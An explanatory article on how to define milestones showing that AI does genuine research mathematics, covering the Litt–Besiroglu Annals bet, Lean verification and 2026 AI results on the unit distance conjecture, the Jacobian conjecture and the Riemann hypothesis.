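# Proposed milestones that would show AI doing genuine research mathematics

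## What research mathematics involves and what a milestone must specify

Milestones for AI in research mathematics are results or scores named in advance as evidence that an AI system can do what research mathematicians do. Proposals include a paper good enough for a leading journal, the solution of a famous open problem (one with no known answer when the AI is given it), a high score on unpublished problems, long stretches of research without human direction, and new concepts that help mathematicians understand their subject. During 2026, AI systems met several of these milestones in part or in full.

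Whether a result meets a milestone often depends on how carefully the milestone is worded. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians generally agree that the contents range from work at the level of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, to claims that are wrong. A forecast that AI "will do research mathematics" is too vague to score against such a collection.

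### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from definitions and established facts to the statement and covers every case. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Every odd number has the form 2a + 1, where a is an integer, and (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This proves the statement for all the infinitely many pairs, which checking examples could not do.

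A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians take seriously but have not proved. One counterexample, a case in which a general claim fails, is enough to refute it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so one might conjecture that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false. An AI system can therefore settle an open problem by proving a conjecture or refuting it. Some counterexamples take a minute to confirm, but a proof may take far longer to check because it can run to a hundred pages.

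Solving problems is only part of research mathematics. The Fields medalist Terence Tao uses it as a case study in his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), but he gives at least equal weight to building new theories. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) treats proof as how mathematicians validate discoveries, and understanding as the deeper goal. Most proposed milestones still concern problems and proofs, probably because those are easier to score.

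### How a result gets accepted

A mathematician who has a proof writes it up and submits it to a journal, whose editors send it to unpaid expert referees. According to the London Mathematical Society, an editor at its own journal first asks several experts whether the paper is likely to meet the journal's standards. A group of editors discusses their advice, and only papers that pass this stage go to one or more reviewers for an in-depth report. In 2024 the journal made its preliminary decision on 82% of papers within three months, and it accepted about 83% of the papers that went to full review.

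Referees judge both whether a proof is correct and whether the result is new and interesting enough to publish. The society's rules on appeals treat these judgements differently. An author may appeal against a rejection that rests on a factual error, but not against the editors' opinion of novelty or significance. For famous problems, which attract many flawed proofs, the society considers a submission only if the argument is exceptionally clear, complete and precise.

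Publishing a mathematics paper is slow. The Illinois Journal of Mathematics asks referees to take about three months over a short or medium-length paper, and the guidelines of the American Mathematical Society (2005) tell editors to write to an author who has waited 12 months without a decision. A Google DeepMind team, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), write in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that the process typically takes more than a year. A milestone that requires publication may therefore be met long after the AI has done the work. In Tao's account, other mathematicians must then digest the published result and work it into the standard theory of the field, a stage that takes longest of all.

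Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require a declaration of AI use and human authors who take full responsibility for correctness. Under these rules, a milestone that requires an Annals paper "by an AI" could not be met, however good the mathematics, so the milestone must instead specify who or what produced the proof.

### What Lean checks

Referees can miss mistakes, and no researcher can personally verify every result that a new proof relies on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck" that Lean helps to relieve. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. A person or an AI system writes a formal proof by putting the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument into code. A small component called the kernel then checks that each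 step follows from what came before. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lean* (2026) that this design lets a trusted kernel check proofs from untrusted sources, which suits AI-generated work.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it that November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

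Even a proof that passes a checker may prove the wrong statement, and no checker can rule this out. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, notes that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement." Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n ≥ 3. Two lines of Lean code seem to express this, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false statement as well formed.

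An expert spots that slip at once, but other statements take far more reading to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The opposite mistake, a misstatement that makes the problem true and easy, is more dangerous for a milestone because Lean would certify a correct proof of the wrong statement.

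Even with a faithful formal proof, most mathematicians still have to trust someone else. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), postdoctoral mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

### Why contests stopped being enough

For some years the obvious test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best pre-university students have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores, with each system solving five problems and earning 35 of 42 points. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Three former medalists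 graded OpenAI's, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

The result was a surprise, and it persuaded many mathematicians to try the tools. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* calls that summer the tipping point. But it was weaker evidence that AI can do research. The people who set an Olympiad problem already have a solution, which usually fills a few pages and needs only standard school theorems. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted that month by Willison (2025), pointed out that contestants average 1.5 hours per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University repeated the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's recollection that he arrived in Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and was unable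 to help any of the researchers there.

Riehl also questioned the test conditions, because systems of this kind often generate many solutions and submit the best, as if several students sat the exam and handed in one paper. The contest's president said that his organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing power used and any human involvement. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two, and argues that solving the other five showed better reliability but no new capability.

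That last objection soon became outdated. *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu made the first perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The contest could not measure progress beyond full marks, and attention had already moved to research problems, including those in exams such as First Proof.

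### The five parts of a milestone

Tao offers a useful template. AI tools will, he writes, "at some expense" and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Every "some" is a blank, and people who fill the blanks differently are making different predictions. He complains that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and the overlap with earlier literature. Put together, his blanks and his complaints come to five things that a usable milestone must fix:

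- Significance: how much the result matters to mathematicians, by a journal's standard, a problem's fame or an expert's grade.
- Novelty: whether the result is new. The chief threat is contamination, the presence of the answer, or most of it, in what the AI was trained on or could look up.
- Autonomy: how far the AI did the mathematics without mathematical help from people. Choosing the approach or throwing out a failed one counts as help, and goes by the name of human steering.
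- Correctness: who or what checks the proof, and who checks that it proves the right statement.
- Disclosed effort: how many problems and attempts the result took, and at what cost.

The parts vary independently. Feng and colleagues grade results separately for autonomy (primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous) and significance (from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough). They rate one of their own papers as essentially autonomous but only level 2 in significance, a broad level that covers most of what professionals publish. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability and significance.

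### A worked example

Suppose two friends, Ruth and Sam, bet on the claim "AI will prove an important theorem by the end of 2027." Ruth says yes, Sam says no, and both are honest.

They first disagree about what counts as "important." They might disagree, for example, about a result like the one Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, obtained with ChatGPT in 2025. He proved that a well-known method for finding the minimum of a function always converges, a question open since 1983. Ruth would call the result important because the question had been open for 42 years. Sam would cite Ryu's own verdict in Quanta Magazine that it was "not the most important problem," though good enough for a top optimization journal. Naming a particular problem would make the milestone easy to judge but would ignore everything else AI might prove. They instead require that a paper submitted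 by the deadline be accepted by one of the five general journals that Feng and colleagues say nearly all mathematicians put at the top.

Next, somebody finds the theorem in an old article, as has happened with real AI results. Feng and colleagues ran their research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It correctly answered 13 of them as Erdős meant them, but nine already had answers in the literature. One of those answers was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Sam says the AI repeated what it had read, and Ruth says it found the proof afresh. They may not be able to settle this from the logs, because a model can absorb an argument in training and reproduce it without looking anything up. So instead they add a condition that other people can test: nobody may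 have published the proof, or its main idea, before the AI produced it, and challengers get six months to search.

A milestone must also specify how much people may help the AI. Ryu kept getting wrong proofs from ChatGPT, picked out the correct steps and fed them back. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues got an elegant proof of a simple case from Google's models, saw from it how the general argument should go, sketched that argument and had the AI fill in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. Ruth would count both cases. Sam would say that people made the discovery with a tool, a position that *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) said a skeptic could still hold in April 2026. Ruth and Sam settle on a rule that people may pose the problem and polish the prose, but may not suggest an approach, supply a step or tell the AI which attempt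 has failed. The developer must also publish the prompts and raw outputs.

The journal's referees should catch errors, but Ruth wants to collect when the paper comes out, and Sam remembers that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over a sign error. Ruth proposes accepting anything that comes with Lean code, but that is too loose. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with such code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and its Lean file covers only a corollary. Ruth could truthfully report that the paper had passed Lean, although the conjecture had not. Ruth and Sam now ask for a formal proof of the main theorem that two independent checkers accept, plus two specialists with no tie to the developer who confirm that the formal statement matches the paper. The journal's verdict is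 then needed only to establish significance, though Ruth must still wait for it.

Effort is the part of a milestone that people most easily forget to specify, because a theorem stays proved however many failures came before it. Ruth reads "AI will prove" as "at least once," while Sam reads it as "AI will be able to do this when asked." In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not reveal how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. The success rate (problems solved divided by problems attempted) was 83% if it tried 12 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000. The rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Aletheia's 13 good answers are 6.5% of the 200 candidate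 solutions that graders could mark right or wrong, but 1.9% of the 700 problems it tried. Ruth and Sam therefore require a list of problems, fixed before the run, and a full count of attempts and costs, and they agree that one success in 50 problems is enough.

The claim has grown to this:

> An AI system will solve at least one of 50 open problems, chosen in advance, by the end of 2027, with no mathematical help from people. No earlier publication contains the proof or its main idea. Two independent checkers accept a formal proof, and two outside specialists confirm that it states the original problem correctly. One of the five top general mathematics journals accepts the paper, which must be submitted by the end of 2027. The developer publishes all prompts, outputs, attempts and costs.

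This wording is much longer, and it makes the bet harder for Ruth to win. If a mathematician gave the AI one useful hint on the way to a celebrated theorem, Sam would keep his money. Ruth might fairly feel that the wording had missed the point, but she and Sam would at least agree on what had happened.

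## A paper good enough for a top journal

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician quoted above on the Olympiad, bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as those in the Annals of Mathematics. Their bet relied on a journal for nearly everything, while the hypothetical Ruth and Sam needed one only to decide whether a theorem was important.

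Mathematicians use "an Annals paper" as shorthand for work near the top of the field. The standard is older than modern AI, so nobody designed it to suit AI, and specialists already know how to apply it. It also takes significance into account, which a benchmark with an answer key does not. Its weakness is that no formula defines it, so editors, referees and experienced readers have to judge whether a paper meets it, and they can disagree.

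### The bet and its market

Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of winning. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in an Annals-level paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

Besiroglu also opened a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts, mostly with play money. The terms in Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, are more exact than most:

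- The best AI models of March 2030 must be capable of generating papers in number theory, the study of whole numbers, at the level of those the Annals published in 2025.
- The AI must do novel research on its own, with no detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics.
- It may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, not counting the cost of training the model.
- Litt judges the outcome.

Litt described the budget as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an Annals paper.

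The terms don't cover failed attempts. One trader asked whether a single paper would be enough. Litt replied that the bet was about a capability, so the AI would have to be able to do it again, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should count by itself. Another trader asked what "repeatable" meant. It could mean that a few thousand runs yield more than one paper, or that the expected cost of a paper is at most $100,000. If one run in 50 succeeded and every run used its full $100,000 budget, a few thousand runs would yield dozens of papers, but each would cost $5 million on average. The reply was in favor of the limit on expected cost, subject to Besiroglu's agreement.

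On October 28, 2025, traders on Besiroglu's market gave him a 63% chance of winning. That fell to 56% by December 17 and was back at 63% on April 19, 2026. All three figures are far above the 25% implied by Litt's odds. One doubter put the probability in single digits because public models still made serious mistakes on any question that was not fairly standard. Another was tempted to bet against Besiroglu but worried that a company might announce success after a lot of undisclosed human guidance.

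### How Litt changed his mind

Litt was known as a skeptic who pushed back against hype. In February 2026 he published an essay on AI and mathematics, prompted by the results of First Proof, an exam of unpublished research problems. He told Scientific American that AI had done better on the exam than he expected. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the essay on the wager: "I now expect to lose this bet." The essay describes the bar as the level of "the best few papers published in 2025," which sounds higher than that of a typical Annals paper. One Manifold trader estimated that the journal publishes around 40 papers a year.

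This was a forecast about 2030. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Litt said that models had still not really succeeded on problems that require creativity. He thinks research differs from contest mathematics because no finite set of known techniques is enough for it.

The evidence became stronger in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture about unit distances. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said that he would have accepted such a paper from a human for the Annals "without any hesitation," as The Decoder reported. Litt held out until August. On the first of that month OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, a model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described each as solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one:

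- Sphere packing: new upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space.
- Codes: much tighter limits on how many strings of zeros and ones there can be if any two must differ in at least a given number of places. Error-correcting codes depend on such collections.
- Non-sofic groups: a proof that some groups, the algebraic systems that describe symmetry, cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets.
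- Connes's rigidity conjecture: a disproof of the claim that certain groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them.
- The permanent: a proof that any arithmetic formula for this quantity, computed from an n × n table of numbers, must have a size of at least the order of n⁴/log n.
- Quantum games: a proof that when two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of an imperfectly winnable game at once, their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially.
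- The closest vector problem: a proof that finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location is hard even approximately. Some cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on related problems.
- Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a certain kind of convex shape.
- Ramsey numbers: a proof that, as the number of colors grows, one can color the links among a faster-than-exponentially growing number of points without making a triangle of a single color.
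- Extremal graph theory: results on two conjectures about how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns.

Ehrhart's problem is the easiest to picture. In the plane, the goal is to find the largest possible area of a shape without dents whose center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Other such points may lie on the edge. The maximum is 4.5, reached by the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whose center of mass is (0, 0). OpenAI's model found the corresponding maximum in every dimension.

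OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison had understood this as the cost of each solution. Either figure is far below Besiroglu's cap of $100,000 per paper, not counting any failed attempts. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each.

Litt said "It's a big deal," as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The AI skeptic Gary Marcus was less sure. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, he pointed out that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had quickly reproduced some of the results, which Marcus took as a sign that Astra might be only an incremental advance. He also suspected that the crucial step was the idea, probably a person's, of running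 this particular search. His first point matters less for the bet, which was about what the best AI models could do, not how far one led the others. The second raises a fair question about autonomy, because a person who chose the approach as well as the problem might have broken a rule against detailed mathematical guidance.

Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months into a five-year bet, giving up his chance at Besiroglu's $250. Yet he told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened," and that he expected it very soon. The Annals had accepted no AI-generated paper, and OpenAI's list of the fields covered by the ten results did not include number theory, the subject named in the bet. His concession is best read as a well-informed forecast that AI would soon meet the terms, rather than a ruling that it already had.

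### One Annals paper or any Annals paper

The August results also exposed an assumption behind the bet. Litt told Be Giant he had assumed that models able to write one paper of Annals quality could write all the others, which he now calls definitely untrue. He said that the high-quality work models do is a "fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do," but that this might change within a year.

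Litt explains that a person needs several abilities to write such a paper, including a feel for which questions matter, a sense of why a statement ought to be true, and the technique to prove it. People rarely succeed without all of these, so a paper is good evidence that its human author has them. In 2025 models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and Litt thought that a human with their knowledge would certainly do very good work. Since the models were not doing it, he concluded that they lacked something essential. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because models could use superhuman strengths in other areas instead.

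A model can therefore reach the Annals level in a way that tells us little about the rest of the bundle. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) reports that on September 1, after the concession, models could work through long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but still struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

A trader in the Manifold thread had warned long before that AI might manage only some kinds of Annals paper by 2030, since some parts of mathematics are like chess and others are not. Litt agreed that the point was subtle. He was unsure how the market should resolve if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and said he would lean toward giving Besiroglu the win in an unclear case. Litt had described the bet as a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians,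 but under this generous rule Besiroglu could win on a narrow run of excellent papers that didn't settle that question.

He tried a broader question in July 2025. Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025) asks whether Litt will believe, in July 2028, that publicly available AI tools outperform most professional mathematicians in every area of research. Traders gave this a 30% chance in August 2025. The wording deals with the sliver problem, but it requires one person to assess all of mathematics.

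### "As good as" and "accepted by"

Besiroglu's terms ask for the quality of an Annals paper. They do not require the Annals to accept one, and the difference is large.

Journal acceptance is public and does not depend on a judge with money at stake, but it is slow. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that publication typically takes more than a year, so a manuscript submitted in August 2026 would probably not appear before late 2027. The lack of an Annals acceptance by December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against the quality of the ten results. The wait may get longer. Sloman (2026) reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, and each proof takes an expert's time to referee, however little it cost to produce.

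Rules on authorship are a second obstacle. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the Annals of Mathematics will list a computer program as an author, and the median forecast in early 2025 was May 2030. The journal's present policy does not allow this. It does allow AI-generated mathematics, but the human authors must describe any idea or proof an AI contributed and say where it appears in the paper. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its ten proofs, so its staff could perhaps submit them under this rule, although the company also considers it a misrepresentation to claim human authorship of a wholly AI-generated proof.

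According to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by over 600 replies from the mathematical community, authors should understand their argument and have verified it themselves. A person who prompts an AI may be unable to do either. A journal's acceptance of an AI-generated paper would then depend partly on whether someone had managed to understand the AI's work. That understanding is valuable, but it doesn't measure the AI's ability.

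Acceptance also would not establish who did the mathematics. Referees can recognize a theorem they already know, which gives some protection against contamination, but experts had overlooked the 1981 remark that solved an Erdős problem. Referees cannot see the conversation that produced the proof. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals urgently need to require detailed accounts of AI use. Such accounts would help, but journals would still have to trust them unless the authors supplied the logs.

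In the clearest reported acceptances so far, AI produced the proofs and human mathematicians wrote the articles. In May 2026 the company Axiom Math said that five leading journals had accepted proofs produced by its technology, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), which does not name the journals. The company's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said that in some cases the system had worked on an open research problem for roughly 24 hours and autonomously produced a complete proof. These papers meet a milestone that requires peer-reviewed, AI-generated proofs, but not one that requires a paper written by AI, and "leading" is a much looser standard than the Annals. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did write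 a paper without human intervention, but its own developers rate that paper well below a major advance.

Relying on Litt's judgment avoids the delay and the authorship rules but makes the result hard to reproduce. Gowers said in May, in comments OpenAI had solicited, that he was ready to accept the unit distance paper, while Litt conceded only in August. Gowers was assessing one paper and Litt a capability in number theory, but a bet with Gowers as judge might still have ended earlier. A panel of number theorists, grading AI and human papers without knowing which was which, would have given a more dependable answer with little extra effort.

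### Whether AI has now met the terms

OpenAI's October 6 release soon answered the objection about number theory. It included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The proof is much more significant than Besiroglu needed.

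On November 20, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Litt had said that an AI proving this theorem autonomously would be enough by itself. Whether Claude did so depends on what Alpöge contributed. It is unclear whether Besiroglu has resolved the Manifold market since Litt conceded. He could reasonably leave it open, because its terms concern the models of March 2030, but he seems very unlikely to lose, since Litt is inclined to give him the benefit of the doubt.

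## Solving a famous open problem

A bet on "Annals quality" needs someone like Litt to judge what counts, but a bet that AI will settle a particular famous problem doesn't, because mathematicians agreed that the problem mattered long before anyone made the bet. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. As a milestone for AI, the Riemann hypothesis has the advantage that no company can change it to suit a model.

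Decades of failed attempts by experts are also better evidence that a problem is hard than the opinion of someone who has just written a test question. And a famous problem is far less likely than an obscure one to have a solution already in the literature. Nine of the "open" Erdős problems that Aletheia answered already had published answers, which had gone unnoticed because few people were looking. Somebody would have noticed a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although the ideas needed for one may already be in print, scattered over many papers.

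Fame leaves autonomy and effort unsettled, and the four main cases of 2026 differ a good deal on both counts.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n, because each point inside it has four nearest neighbors, and counting every point's neighbors counts each pair twice.

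Erdős did better using number theory. On a grid of whole-number points, each point has 12 others at distance 5: four along the rows and columns, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes these distances 1, which gives nearly 6n pairs. Using distance 65 instead gives each point 36 partners, for nearly 18n pairs. As the grid grows, the best multiplier of n keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

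Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best upper bound mathematicians could prove, which dates from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an OpenAI model showed that the conjecture is false. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The conjecture describes what happens as n grows, so no single set of points can disprove it. A disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that every arrangement in it has enough unit distances.

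Gowers's readiness to accept the paper for the Annals is strong evidence that the result is significant. But his judgment concerns the finished argument, so it doesn't show how many other problems OpenAI had tried or how much its staff had steered the model.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The second famous conjecture to be settled was about whether certain calculations can be undone. For example, the rule that turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into (x + y², y) can be undone, because the original pair can be recovered from the result (u, v) using y = v and x = u − v². Both the rule and its reverse are polynomials, meaning they use only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

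The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. For this rule it equals 1 everywhere. The rule (x, y) → (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero on the line x = 0. The plane folds over along that line, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both land on (1, 0), and the result alone doesn't determine the starting point.

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This became the Jacobian conjecture, usually stated for complex numbers and any number of variables. Roughly, it claims that if a polynomial map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place. Mathematicians proposed many proofs over the years, but they kept turning out to be wrong.

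In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Claude Fable 5. An explicit counterexample to this conjecture is unusually easy to verify. Standard algebra software can confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different points give the same result. (An older theorem guarantees that every counterexample has such a pair of points.) Neither a long review by a referee nor a proof checker is essential.

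Finding one is much harder than checking it. Three polynomials of degree 4 in three variables have 105 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^50 combinations, far too many to try blindly. A person or a model has to work out where to look, and the finished formulas do not show which of them did.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage writes that Alpöge, perhaps more than any other individual, has proved adept at "sculpting AI to prove new theorems." Persiflage can't say how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. If the skill matters a lot, a result by Alpöge and Claude is weaker evidence of what Claude would do for somebody else.

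### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version that needs little background. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. About one number in 14 near one million would then be prime. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to n differs from the count predicted this way by at most roughly √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Up to one million, the predicted count is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below the square root of one million, which is 1,000.

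The technical version concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Its "nontrivial zeros" are complex inputs at which the function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, they all lie on a single line, where the real part of the input is 1/2. Zeros further to the right would allow larger errors. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October 2026, puts every zero within 3/8 of the line, so the error grows no faster than about n^(7/8). When n grows 10,000-fold, n^(7/8) grows about 3,200-fold, while √n grows only 100-fold.

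In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications of the weaker October result "staggering," because most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. The full hypothesis was better known, and *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from that February, introduced it as perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

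Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a new result on a related problem as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. That was a fair account at the time, but it was out of date before the end of the year.

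#### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge announced the proof on November 20 in a four-page note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The note's timeline starts with AI-generated work from a rival company, a result on a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on October 6. It ends 41 days later, on November 16, with the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

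Sergei Stepanov's method, from the late 1960s, proves a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation over a finite set of numbers. The method is to construct a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 10 solutions. The repeats, which mathematicians call multiplicity, make the bound sharp.

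Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers offer no obvious equivalent, since nobody knows a useful way to differentiate the number 7. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. This led him and Claude to chains of "theta lifts," operations that transfer a highly symmetric function to a different group of symmetries. Each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity.

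Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this proposal to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." He writes that Claude made tens of contributions like it and "far outpaced me near the finish line."

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the note as crediting Claude with the chain of lifts itself. Alpöge's wording is less clear. He says the earlier ideas "led us" to examine chains, and gives Claude sole credit only for the length. Either way, he chose the approach, which is human steering by any ordinary standard. The proof would fail the rule Ruth and Sam settled on, and it probably isn't the autonomous proof that Litt said would decide his bet with Besiroglu.

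The note is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and published it a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of that timing. Persiflage reads the note partly as a "paean to Claude," and an enthusiastic collaborator could easily give the model too much credit or forget how many of its bad suggestions he threw away. The full record of the conversations would be much better evidence than anyone's memory. Persiflage writes of the human half of the work, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

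#### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with no human-readable version. Maier reports that volunteers unpacked 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones). No team could check this by reading, so the case became a large test of whether mathematicians could accept a proof because a computer had verified it.

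They already had a procedure. Eight days earlier, the Xena blog had set out four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the day after Alpöge's announcement, answers each of them:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
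- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Two independent tools found an exact match.
- Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Breitner's was one of them, and a second also came with a formal proof of its own correctness.

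The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Using a pre-existing statement was particularly valuable because neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the problem easier. Volunteers also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders for missing steps. According to Maier, some of the longest runs had not finished as of November 22, but no checker had rejected anything.

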